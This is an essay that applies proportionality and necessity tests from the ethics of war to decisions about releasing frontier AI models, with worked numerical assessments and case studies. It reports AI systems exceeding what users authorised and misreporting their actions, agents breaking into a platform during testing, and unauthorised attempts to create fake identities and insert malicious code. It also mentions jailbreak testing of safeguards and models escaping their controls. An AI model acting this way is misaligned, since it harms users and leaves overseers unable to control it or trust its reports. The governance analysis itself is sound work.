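| Option | Main benefit it adds | Main harm it adds |
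|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The company's own research | The model escapes its controls, or staff misuse it |
| Restricted release to software maintainers | Repairs to widely used software | Partners leak or misuse their access |
| General release with safeguards | Everyday uses | Some criminals get past the safeguards |
| General release without safeguards | Security work by people the developer has not vetted | Any user can get help with an attack |
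| Published weights | Research that needs no permission from the developer | The developer can no longer withdraw the model |

An option has to pass the proportionality test against every safer option, not just the one before it on the list. Otherwise a developer could make full release look good by comparing it with a badly designed restricted release, such as one that admits a few large customers and no maintainers. For the same reason, outsiders who check the assessment need to ask which options the developer left out.

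### Why there is not always a duty to wait

Delay is an unusual alternative because one can always delay again. The philosopher Michael Walzer, whom Hurka quotes, says that requiring war to be a last resort would make it impossible if we took the requirement literally, because "we can never reach lastness". A developer can always run another test, just as diplomats can always send another note or hold another meeting.

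Hurka answers that we should assess the alternatives to war as we assess war itself, by asking how much good they may do, how likely they are to do it, and what harm will follow if they fail. For example, another round of diplomacy might make the eventual war bloodier. Before the Gulf War, many commentators wanted a negotiated Iraqi withdrawal from Kuwait. Hurka objects that Iraq would have demanded concessions, such as over some disputed islands, and that giving in to aggression often encourages more of it.

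On this view, a developer must wait another month only if waiting is likely to reduce the harm enough to justify what people lose in the meantime. If maintainers repair flaws or engineers strengthen the safeguards during that month, the eventual release will be safer. If neither happens, the delay postpones both the harm and the benefits.

Delaying a release does harm beyond postponing its benefits. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between a company's internal and public models makes AI more likely to outpace society's ability to understand it and react. The gap also concentrates power and deprives outsiders of tools for safety research and for coordinating with one another. These harms are serious, but a restricted release to independent researchers would avoid some of them, so they count more strongly against complete secrecy than against a gradual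 release.

Delay can also cost companies and their investors money. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that investors might value AI companies less if the government could delay their most valuable products. That would be a real loss, but if money cannot outweigh a serious risk of mass death, the loss does not justify shortening a delay that would reduce such a risk.

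### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That flaw had survived for 27 years.

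Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. It also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering comparable abilities to everyone.

Events in the next few weeks strengthened the case for restriction. In May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, and that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. Letting the public look for more flaws would have added little protection then, and intruders could have exploited the ones nobody had fixed. It was easier to justify giving access to organisations that maintain other software, because they could make repairs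 that the first partners could not. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Sceptics doubted that the model was so dangerous. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes one who suspected hype and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. Some outsiders could, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from earlier ones and significantly better at multi-step simulated attacks.

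Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) partly supports the sceptics. It estimates that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. But the model's advantage at finding flaws was unclear, because the companies taking part had also started spending far more on the search. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library on which the maintainers had already used other AI tools.

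The case for restriction is stronger if older models were already good at finding flaws, because defenders without access to Mythos Preview then lost less than they might have feared. A full release would have given attackers a large advance in turning flaws into working attacks. Defenders also get some benefit from that ability, because a model that can exploit a flaw can confirm that it is real, which saves maintainers from chasing false alarms.

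On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview that the company kept for selected users. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. They pass these requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

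Anthropic went ahead because it judged that the safeguards had become strong enough. Outsiders competing for a reward had found no universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around the safeguards, in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though the AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests, including most of those in biology and chemistry, and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner.

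The wider release, which had safeguards, was much easier to justify than one without them, because it gave the public most of the model's everyday uses and blocked much of the help that criminals would want. Its main drawback was for biologists, who might have used the model to develop medicines. Anthropic planned to recover some of that lost benefit by giving selected researchers a version without the biology safeguards.

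Within days, the US government challenged the judgment that the safeguards were good enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that officials worried the safeguards might be bypassed, and that the Commerce Department suspended foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic then disabled the models for all customers. It called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

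Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that there is no shared standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Without one, a company and a regulator can follow the same procedure and still disagree about whether a release with safeguards passes the proportionality test.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Limiting access to trusted users works best when the main danger is misuse. OpenAI faced that danger in August 2026, when it slowed the release of its Astra model because of potentially critical cybersecurity risks, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. OpenAI's next decision, about GPT-6.1 Astra, concerned the model's own conduct.

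OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Ray (2026) reported in late September, in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, that the company would not do so. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said this was because the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within what users had authorised and at truthfully reporting what it had done.

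Vetting customers would do little about these faults. An honest hospital could ask an agent to tidy up its appointment list, and the agent could alter medical records without permission and then deny it. A useful restriction would have to limit what the model can do, for example by keeping it away from live records, but an agent that cannot act on real accounts loses much of its value. That favours withholding the model, particularly if customers could keep using its predecessor and so lost only what the new model would have added.

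The scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, who works on AI governance at Oxford, wanted independent oversight of such decisions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approved of the outcome but objected to a private company making the decision.

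Outsiders need less evidence to accept shelving a product than to accept releasing it. On Lazar's account, the necessity condition limits harmful acts, so an option that harms nobody does not have to meet it. But shelving a product harms nobody only if the company also stops using the model internally.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

By November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen sources cited in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The sources described these models as difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use as a long-term policy, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

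OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. It also said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests.

Anthropic is right that internal use should be assessed as a harmful option, not treated as a harmless baseline. Internal use is already common. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily for coding, generating data and work as an agent. The company described the model as one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release.

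Models have already done damage outside the company developing them before their release. OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unauthorised actions when it tested Anthropic and OpenAI models for hacking ability, according to the same article. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

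Outsiders also have fewer chances to notice a problem with an internal model. In the Future of Life Institute's survey *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), OpenAI answered that outside safety tests had finished only after broad internal deployment. Testing a model before public release can therefore be too late to protect the people whom internal use endangers.

Keeping a model inside the company prevents most misuse by the public, but it gives much less protection against a model that escapes its controls. It also denies outsiders most of the benefits while leaving them exposed to some of the danger. Internal use can therefore fail the proportionality test even when it would do less total harm than a public release. If a company cannot reliably contain a model, the important comparison is between running it and not running it.

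Some insiders favour a compromise in which the company keeps the model but sells products based on it for fields such as science and mathematics. For example, a company could have the model search for new materials and publish only the results that its staff had checked. Outsiders would get some of the benefits without direct access, but the company would still be running the model, so it would need to show that it could contain the model.

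Stopping training altogether is harder to assess, because its effect depends partly on whether other companies stop too. Lazar imagines three people under attack. Acting alone, each can save himself only by killing, but together they could subdue all three attackers without killing anyone. Like the five developers who each expected the others to release, each of them can propose the joint option but can't choose it alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly praised a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits, so OpenAI should include trying to negotiate such limits among its alternatives.

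## A worked assessment with numbers

Suppose a model finds and repairs flaws in software and also does general office work. Its developer could release it to everyone with safeguards, or restrict it to hospitals, utilities and software maintainers. The figures below are invented and are in expected lives over one year, so a one-in-ten chance of 1,000 deaths counts as 100. The required margin k is 3, so the benefits must be at least three times the harms.

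| | Full release | Restricted release |
|---|---|---|
| Protective benefits | 600 | 500 |
| Wider benefits | 3,000 | 300 |
| Direct harms | 100 | 20 |
| Misuse harms | 400 | 30 |

Protective benefits are deaths prevented, for example by keeping a hospital's computers running. Wider benefits are saved time and extra income, minus the income that other people lose. The developer converts these wider benefits into lives at an invented rate of $10 million per life, so $30 billion counts as 3,000 lives. Direct harms are deaths from the model's own mistakes, and misuse harms are deaths that criminals cause with its help. The baseline is a world in which nobody runs the model, even inside the company.

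The restricted release keeps five-sixths of the protective benefits because defenders gain a lot from having a model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race over software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit and strike. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it. If both sides get a new model at once, the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. If defenders get it first, they can fix flaws while attackers are still using an older model. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public had access to the model. The paper's capability figures come from a panel of language models, so its result supports the idea that early access helps defenders, but not the figure of 500.

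In a real assessment, the misuse figure would be among the hardest to estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the harm attackers do with little or no AI. Experts then judge how much a model with certain test scores would change each part of the estimate, and repeated simulations turn their uncertainty into a range of estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to hacking. It separates three ways a model can increase harm: more attacks, a higher success rate, and larger or better defended victims.

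### Each release on its own

The table compares each release with the baseline. Direct harms always count in full.

| Option | Benefits counted | Weight of misuse | Benefits | 3 × harms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Protective | Full | 600 | 1,500 | Fails |
| Full release | Protective | Half | 600 | 900 | Fails |
| Full release | Protective | None | 600 | 300 | Passes |
| Full release | All | Full | 3,600 | 1,500 | Passes |
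| Restricted release | Protective | Full | 500 | 150 | Passes |

The restricted release passes even on the strictest assumptions, so the developer can justify it without settling which benefits count or how much misuse matters. Whether full release passes depends on the answers to both questions. If only protective benefits count, full release passes only if misuse is given a quarter of its full weight or less, and giving it so little weight is hard to defend.

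When misuse has full weight, the protective benefits of full release are 1.2 times its harms. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), which illustrates British government guidance on assessing public spending, includes an invented proposal with the same ratio. It counts this proposal, Option Willow, as a gain to society of £581,000. Full release would pass a cost-benefit test of that kind, but it fails the proportionality test when k is 3.

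The main guidance, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), warns officials not to reject a proposal just because its ratio of benefits to costs is below a fixed figure, such as two. A ratio leaves out effects that nobody could price. This objection applies less to k, which limits what one may do to bystanders and does not measure value for money. A developer should still list the effects it could not express in lives, such as a greater concentration of power, and say whether they might change the result.

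### The step from restricted to full release

If all benefits count, both restricted and full release are proportionate, so the choice between them depends on what full release adds. Compared with restricted release, it adds 100 in protective benefits, 2,700 in wider benefits, 80 in direct harms and 370 in misuse harms.

| Benefits counted | Weight of misuse | Added benefits | 3 × added harms | Result |
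|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective | Full | 100 | 1,350 | Fails |
| Protective | Half | 100 | 795 | Fails |
| Protective | None | 100 | 240 | Fails |
| All | Full | 2,800 | 1,350 | Passes |

Counting only protective benefits, the step from restricted to full release fails even if misuse has no weight, because it would save 100 more people but the model's own mistakes would kill 80 more. Full release passed on its own under the same assumptions, so it is proportionate but unnecessary. A developer could therefore show that misuse should have no weight and still have to choose the restricted release.

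The step passes if at least 46 percent of the wider benefits count. Full release is proportionate on its own if at least 30 percent count, so if the share is between 30 and 46 percent, full release is again proportionate but unnecessary.

The rate for converting money into lives has the same effect. At $20 million per life, the same income and saved time are worth half as many lives, and the step passes narrowly, by 1,450 to 1,350. At $25 million it fails, by 1,180 to 1,350. A reader given only the figure of 3,000 lives could not tell that the result depends on the rate chosen.

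### A very small chance of killing everyone

Now suppose that full release also adds a small chance, p, of killing all 8 billion people. If all benefits count and misuse has full weight, the step passes only if

2,800 ≥ 3 × (450 + 8,000,000,000 × p)

Without the catastrophe, the step passed with 1,450 to spare. Dividing that by 24 billion, which is three times the world's population, gives a break-even probability of about 6 in 100 million. If the step raises the chance of catastrophe by more than that, it fails the test and the developer should keep the release restricted.

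Lowering the margin k to 1 would raise the limit on the chance of human extinction only to about 29 in 100 million. No test of a model can show that the chance is that low, so the developer would need some other argument for ignoring it. Smaller catastrophes are easier to assess. If the worst outcome were a pandemic that killed a million people, the limit at the original margin would be about 1 in 2,000.

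These calculations assume that the restricted release adds no chance of extinction. If we count only protective benefits, it passed by only 350, so it would fail if its chance of killing everyone were above about 1.5 in 100 million. Vetting customers lowers that chance if the main danger is misuse, but helps much less if the model itself might escape.

### Which figures decided the result

HM Treasury asks officials to test how a result changes when their assumptions change, and to calculate switching values, the figures at which an option stops being worthwhile. In its example, Option Willow's initial investment could rise from £2 million to about £2.58 million before its costs equalled its benefits. The next table gives switching values for the choice between the two releases.

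| Input | Figure used | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wider benefits that count | None or all | Crossing 46 percent |
| Added chance of killing 8 billion people, if all benefits count | Zero | More than about 6 in 100 million |
| k, if all benefits count | 3 | More than about 6.2 |
| k, if only protective benefits count | 3 | About 0.2 or less |
| Weight of misuse | Full | Nothing between none and full |
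| Misuse under restricted release, if only protective benefits count | 30 | More than about 147, when restricted release fails too |

Except in the row about its weight, misuse has full weight throughout.

The weight given to misuse matters less than one might expect from the long dispute about it. Changing the weight can affect whether full release is better than no release, but not whether full release is better than restricted release. The exact value of k also matters little, since any value from 2 to 6 leads to the same choice.

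The developer should therefore concentrate its written assessment on the wider benefits and the chance of catastrophe. It has to explain which wider benefits count, why they may outweigh deaths, and how it converted them into lives. It also has to explain why full release would not add even a tiny chance of catastrophe, or why that chance should not decide the matter. For the restricted release, the developer needs evidence that the selected organisations would achieve most of the protective benefits, but its estimate of misuse can be rough, because misuse could be almost five times as high as expected before that release failed the test.

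Developers may also overestimate every benefit and underestimate every harm. HM Treasury tells officials to raise their cost estimates and lower their benefit estimates, using the average errors in their past forecasts. Suppose the developer cuts every benefit by a fifth and raises every harm by half. The restricted release still passes on protective benefits alone, by 400 to 225. If all benefits count, the step to full release passes by only 2,240 to 2,025. A developer that has made few comparable releases would have to guess the size of these corrections, so it should not rely on such a narrow margin.

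*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate the harm from real models, and its results are a similar mixture of firm and fragile. For each kind of cyberattack, it multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. It then adds up the results, subtracts the damage that would happen without AI, and adjusts for who has access.

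For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, they estimate that public access would add about $67.9 billion of damage a year. They compare this with a limit of $1 billion, which they borrow from California's definition of a catastrophic risk, although the law applies it to a single incident. Most of the estimated damage comes from common attacks such as phishing. Even if defenders' use of AI cancelled all of that damage, more than $18 billion would remain, still far above the limit.

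Their result for vetted access is much less certain. Staying below $1 billion would require restrictions to reduce effective exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. Whether they do depends on how well the developer checks identities, detects misuse and prevents theft of the model. Anterola and colleagues had to choose these figures themselves, and they limit their strong claims to public access.

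Their calculation also leaves out benefits, so a release that exceeds the limit is not necessarily disproportionate. They say the calculation does not determine release decisions. A developer could use their method to estimate H, but would need to estimate B separately.

### Common errors

One error is to subtract deaths prevented from deaths caused before applying k. Full release causes 500 deaths and prevents 600, so an assessor might report that it does no net harm and passes for any value of k. A "net lives saved" figure with no separate total for harms is a sign of this error. In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka gives more weight to the harms an act directly causes than to the benefits it produces, and subtracting first removes that extra weight. For example, a war that kills 10,000 civilians to save 100,000 and a war that kills 910,000 to save a million both save a net 90,000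 lives, but when k is 3, only the first is proportionate.

An assessor can also count one benefit twice by listing it under two headings. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) groups the benefits of publishing a model's weights into transparency and oversight, AI research, wider adoption and innovation, and the sharing of benefits and power. These headings are reasonable for a discussion, but they overlap. If academics examine a model and discover how to prevent an accident, their work is both oversight and research. Suppose 300 of the 600 protective benefits came from work like this, and the assessor listed them under both headings. The total would rise to 900, and full release would narrowly pass with misuse at half weight. A reader can catch the error by checking which people each entry counts as saved and whether another entry counts them too.

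Marginal risk, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it, covers only harms, so many assessors are likely to apply the baseline to harms and not to benefits. If rivals would supply 80 percent of both, full release adds 120 in benefits and 300 in harms, and it still fails. An assessor who reduces only the harms compares 600 in benefits with 300 in harms and wrongly passes the release. An assessment that lists "additional" harms but "total" benefits has made this error.

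Leaving out internal use makes two options look safer than they are. Suppose 15 of the restricted release's 20 direct harms come from the company's own use of the model. An assessor who treats that use as part of the baseline will enter only 5, and will also record no harm for keeping the model inside the company. If internal use has no protective benefits of its own, it fails by 0 to 45. A row that shows no harm from withholding a model the company's staff use every day is a sign of this mistake. Anterola and colleagues avoid it by assessing internal use as one of several deployment options. But their cyber estimate covers only misuse by people, so a developer would have to add the danger that the model escapes its controls.

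Governments may also leave out people abroad if they follow their usual rules for assessing policies. HM Treasury normally counts only effects on UK residents. If 300 of the 500 deaths from full release were abroad and all 600 people saved were at home, a department following this rule would compare 600 with 600 and approve the release. Assessors should therefore state how many deaths they expect and where.

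Finally, an assessor can choose k after seeing the result. With misuse at half weight, the protective benefits of full release are exactly twice its harms, so a developer that wants to release the model might decide that two is a reasonable margin. Outsiders should be suspicious if k is just low enough for the release to pass, or if the developer used a higher figure for an earlier model with similar benefits and victims. A developer can address that suspicion by publishing k and the reasons for it before estimating the benefits and harms.

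## Whether the test gives a definite answer

Publishing k in advance shows that a developer did not pick the figure to suit one model, but it does not show that the figure is right. Another honest developer might set k at 8 instead of 2 and reach the opposite verdict on the same release. Critics of proportionality in war complain more broadly that the test so rarely gives a definite answer that decision-makers can nearly always claim to have passed it.

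The complaint that the test gives no definite answer combines three objections: the facts are often unknown, the goods and harms may be too different to weigh against each other, and there are rival versions of the test. These objections need separate answers. For example, better evidence helps with unknown facts but can't settle which version of the test to use.

### Unknown facts

Before bombing a building, an army has to estimate how many civilians are inside. According to the website Just Security, the Israeli army has done this by comparing phone and Wi-Fi use in each neighbourhood with prewar levels to work out what share of the residents had left, then assuming that the same share had left every building. If half the neighbourhood had gone, officers presumed that a building that normally housed ten people now held five. They did not usually watch the building to check. The real number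 could have been zero, or more than ten if relatives had moved in.

Other facts can't be observed because they concern what would have happened if people had acted differently. In the Kosovo war, NATO's aircraft flew above 15,000 feet, which kept them out of reach of anti-aircraft fire but made their bombing less accurate. To judge this tactic, we have to estimate how many civilians would have been spared, and how many aircrew would have died, if the aircraft had flown lower. Hurka finds it hard to believe that occasionally flying lower, especially when pilots were identifying targets by eye, would have led to more NATO deaths than it prevented among civilians. He has no precise figures, but he thinks the difference is large enough that he doesn't need them.

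The question of whether a release is proportionate may have an answer even when missing facts make that answer hard to know. Missing facts also make every other rule that depends on consequences hard to apply. The difficulty is greatest when nobody can defend even a rough probability, as may be true of human extinction.

### Values with no common scale

Even complete knowledge of the facts might not settle whether an act is proportionate. Hurka runs into this problem when he asks whether a country may kill to defend its independence. Some invaders want only to replace the government and will spare citizens who do not resist. Richard Norman and David Rodin argue that killing such invaders is disproportionate, because they threaten only political rights and nobody may kill a man to stop him from interfering with a vote.

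Hurka replies that an invasion differs from one lost vote in three ways. It violates millions of people's rights for many years, the invader threatens to kill anyone who resists, and citizens regard their country as a kind of home. He thinks these features together justify killing, even if none does alone.

But Hurka cannot say how much killing self-government and a national home justify. He is confident that a large democracy may fight a conventional war against an invader, and that NATO should not have risked nuclear war over Czechoslovakia. He is unsure about countries like Kuwait, which was small and undemocratic, and about sparsely inhabited territories like the Falklands. Deciding those cases requires weighing these goods against death and suffering, and he finds the considerations "irreducibly diverse". Philosophers can sometimes compare two goods by finding a deeper value that both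 serve. He finds none here, so he relies on intuition, which gives no clear answer in the cases between the extremes.

A release can raise the same difficulty. Suppose it would speed up research in mathematics but also make it easier for governments to spy on dissidents, and an assessor cannot say which matters more. If the benefit and the harm were exactly equal, a slightly larger gain for mathematics would be enough to justify the release. It probably wouldn't be enough, which suggests that the two are not equal and that there may be no exact rate at which one makes up for the other.

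The worked assessment avoided this problem by converting income and saved time into lives. A developer that weighs only deaths prevented against deaths caused doesn't need to make that conversion. This is a practical reason, as well as the moral one, to count only protective benefits, since the test then gives a more definite answer.

Comparing lives with lives is also somewhat imprecise. Hurka gives a country's own soldiers and enemy civilians roughly equal weight, but he concludes only that it is wrong to kill significantly more civilians than the number of soldiers saved. He does not conclude that killing 101 civilians to save 100 soldiers must be wrong.

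### Rival versions of the rule

Walzer (2020), in *Proportionality and Responsibility*, calls proportionality arguments "highly elastic", a criticism he has made since the 1970s. In his standard example, the Allies in the Second World War want to bomb a German tank factory in a working-class neighbourhood. Stopping tank production is so valuable that almost any number of civilian deaths could seem proportionate. But if the target is one team firing rockets from the front of an apartment building, even a few deaths seem excessive. Walzer thinks the rule once permitted almost everything and now comes close to forbidding war altogether.

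The test's result depends heavily on how broadly the attacker describes the benefit. Stopping one rocket team may save few people, whereas ending all the rocket attacks could save many. Walzer thinks it is better to consider the broader benefit, but doing so also makes it easier for an attacker to justify deaths.

An aim can also expand during a war. In 1950, the United States entered the Korean War to drive North Korean forces back across the border. After its early successes, it set out to unify Korea. Losses that were excessive for restoring a border might seem acceptable for unification, which could prevent later wars. Similarly, a developer could start with the aim of repairing hospital software, then claim that the release will keep its country ahead in AI once its estimate of the harm rises. If the developer has to list the benefits before it estimates the harms, outsiders can notice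 the change.

Some supposed versions of the rule are mistaken. In 2006, Hezbollah fighters raided Israel, killing eight soldiers and capturing two, and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, soon called Israel's response disproportionate. Walzer thinks Annan was comparing the response with the raid, as in a family feud where each side may kill as many as it has lost. In war, the response should instead be weighed against the harm it will prevent.

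The remaining versions are harder to dismiss, but they sometimes agree. In the worked assessment, the restricted release passed on every view about benefits and misuse, so the developer needs to defend a particular version only if it wants to release the model to everyone.

### How experts apply the rule

Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable protection*, tested whether people who know the rule agree about what it permits. Their sample had three groups:

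- 289 academic experts in the law and ethics of war, from 11 countries;
- 234 military officers from the United States and Israel; and
- 960 American citizens.

The participants read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

The academics and officers understood the principle in the abstract, and their answers changed when relevant facts changed. The ordinary citizens did worse on this measure. But neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves. Statman and colleagues conclude that the principle may not protect civilians reliably even when armies sincerely try to follow it.

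The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* reports that Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the institute that the researchers had hoped experts could supply the coefficient that converts the military value of an attack into a permitted number of deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he said. This coefficient has much the same function as k.

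An earlier experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), gives more detail about where disagreement comes from. The participants were 331 Israeli legal experts, half of them lawyers studying for a master's degree. Each read one of 16 versions of a plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza and judged whether it was proportionate. The versions combined four descriptions of the plan's goal with four levels of danger to people's rights. The table shows how approval changed with each successive improvement in the plan.

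| Change in the plan | Change in approval (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents an attack instead of punishing one | +20.0 | Yes |
| The attack would probably be severe | −1.2 | No |
| The targets are senior terrorists | +7.6 | No |
| Capturing the targets is not feasible | +13.6 | Borderline |
| The strike is outside the city, with fewer bystanders | +23.7 | Yes |
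| The targets are on a motorcycle, so passengers are less likely | +1.9 | No |

The experts' judgments varied with the type of goal and the danger to bystanders, but not measurably with the severity of the attack the strike would prevent. The wording or the sample size might explain that. If the tendency is real, people judging whether to release a model might notice that the release would protect hospitals but pay too little attention to how many patients it would save.

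Judgments varied greatly with political views. Respondents who called themselves hawks on the Arab-Israeli conflict had a 90.9 percent chance of judging a plan proportionate, compared with 78.1 percent for those in the centre and 52.1 percent for doves. Yet there was no sign that hawks and doves responded differently to the facts. Both groups were more likely to approve of a safer plan, but doves started from a much lower level of approval. In terms of the inequality, they agreed about what raises B or H but seemed to disagree about k.

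The researchers compared a single question about balance with a longer test that also asked whether the goal was worthy, whether the plan would work and whether it limited the harm as far as practicable. Fewer plans passed the longer test, but its results were no more responsive to the facts and no less tied to politics. A detailed checklist for releases might likewise make approval harder to get without reducing the influence of assessors' enthusiasm for AI or their fear of it.

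The experiment covered one divisive policy in one country, and the plans were hypothetical. It also could not randomly assign people's politics, so other differences between hawks and doves may explain part of the gap. But the gap is large enough to matter, and people who disagree about AI may be just as divided.

De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (*In Bello Proportionality*, 2022) doubt that experts who disagree so widely can give soldiers practical guidance. They suggest approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of a good person instead of from rules or totals of good and harm. One might then ask whether a commander showed courage, compassion and good judgment in deciding to attack.

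This may be good advice for training officers, but it is less useful to outsiders who want to check a release, because they can examine a company's estimates much more easily than its executives' characters. Good people may also disagree about what compassion requires when both releasing a model and withholding it will lead to deaths. Still, *In Bello Proportionality* points out that a list of approved calculations can't replace people who take the harm seriously.

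### What remains clear

A vague test can still give clear results. Suppose reasonable people put k anywhere between 2 and 8. Dividing the benefits by the harms in the worked assessment then gives three kinds of result.

| Comparison | Benefits counted | Benefits ÷ harms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release against none | Protective | 10 | Passes for everyone |
| Full release against none | Protective | 1.2 | Fails for everyone |
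| Full release against none | All | 7.2 | Disputed |
| Full release against restricted | Protective | 0.2 | Fails for everyone |
| Full release against restricted | All | 6.2 | Disputed |

Uncertainty about the benefits and harms widens the disputed range. If the true values could each be half or twice the estimate, the estimated ratio could be up to four times too high or too low. A release would then pass for everyone only if its estimated ratio were at least 32, and fail for everyone only if it were below 0.5. Most of the clear results in the table would no longer be clear. The step from restricted to full release would still clearly fail if only protective benefits counted, because its estimated ratio of 0.2 would be well below 2 even if multiplied by four.

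The test gives its clearest answers when there is a serious chance of catastrophe. In the worked assessment, even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would make full release fail the test for any k between 2 and 8. Somebody would still have to show that the chance was roughly that high, but the answer would not depend on fine moral distinctions.

People can disagree about whether a case is clear, though. According to a reply to Walzer in the magazine America, nobody needed a precise calculation to see that the United States used disproportionate force when it invaded Panama in 1989 to arrest the country's leader, Manuel Noriega. The government that ordered the invasion evidently disagreed. Hurka's nuclear war is a better example, because hardly anyone who agreed that the risk was as he describes would defend taking it.

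*The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, Gisel's report on a 2016 meeting of international experts, describes two ways the law deals with unclear cases. Under the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I, the interests of civilians should prevail in cases that leave room for hesitation. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes a disproportionate attack a war crime only if the expected harm is "clearly excessive", so a commander can break the proportionality rule without committing a war crime under the statute.

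Both ideas would suit AI. A developer that cannot tell whether a release passes the test could choose the safer option. A government could reserve its severest penalties for releases that fail every reasonable version of the test. The preference for safety should apply only to serious doubts about serious harm. Otherwise a developer could never release anything, since somebody can always imagine a disaster.

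In *On Proportionality*, published in The New Republic, Walzer argues that the calculations are necessary but will not supply the most important moral limits on war. His solution is to ask additional questions that don't require a total, including whether the attackers could have achieved their goal another way and whether they took risks themselves to protect civilians. He does not say how much risk soldiers must accept, but thinks we can sometimes tell that they have accepted too little. For example, an army that warns civilians to leave an area may not then attack it indiscriminately, because some of them will be too old or ill to go.

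In Walzer's clearest case, a junior officer proposes changing an attack plan that already passes the proportionality test. The change would put soldiers in less danger and civilians in more, but the attack would still be proportionate. Walzer thinks the army should refuse. By the same reasoning, a developer should not cut a month of safety testing to save money if the public would bear the added risk, even if the release would still be proportionate. One can reach this verdict without knowing k, by looking at who gains from the change and who it endangers.

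### The reasonable commander

The law relies on the judgment of a reasonable commander rather than a fixed number. This standard rules out recklessness, but it does not give one correct answer, because two reasonable commanders may disagree about an attack that both consider difficult.

A standard like this depends on training. Walzer wants officers to study real cases in which others applied the rules well or badly, and to practise applying the rules themselves. The officers Statman and colleagues surveyed understood the principle but still disagreed. Training can therefore prevent some bad decisions without producing agreement on the hard ones.

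A "reasonable developer" standard would have less experience to draw on. Deciding whether to release dangerous models is not a recognised profession, and few people have made such a decision more than a handful of times. If courts or regulators took reasonable developers to be whoever now runs the leading companies, they would also be judging the industry by its own habits. The standard would mean more if it required developers to take specific steps, such as seeking outside technical advice and considering a restricted release.

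### Casualty cut-offs and capability thresholds

Some armies have tried to make decisions more consistent by setting numerical limits. In the US military, a strike needs approval from someone more senior if the expected number of civilian deaths is above the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". If the value were ten, an officer could approve a strike expected to kill eight civilians but would have to refer one expected to kill twelve.

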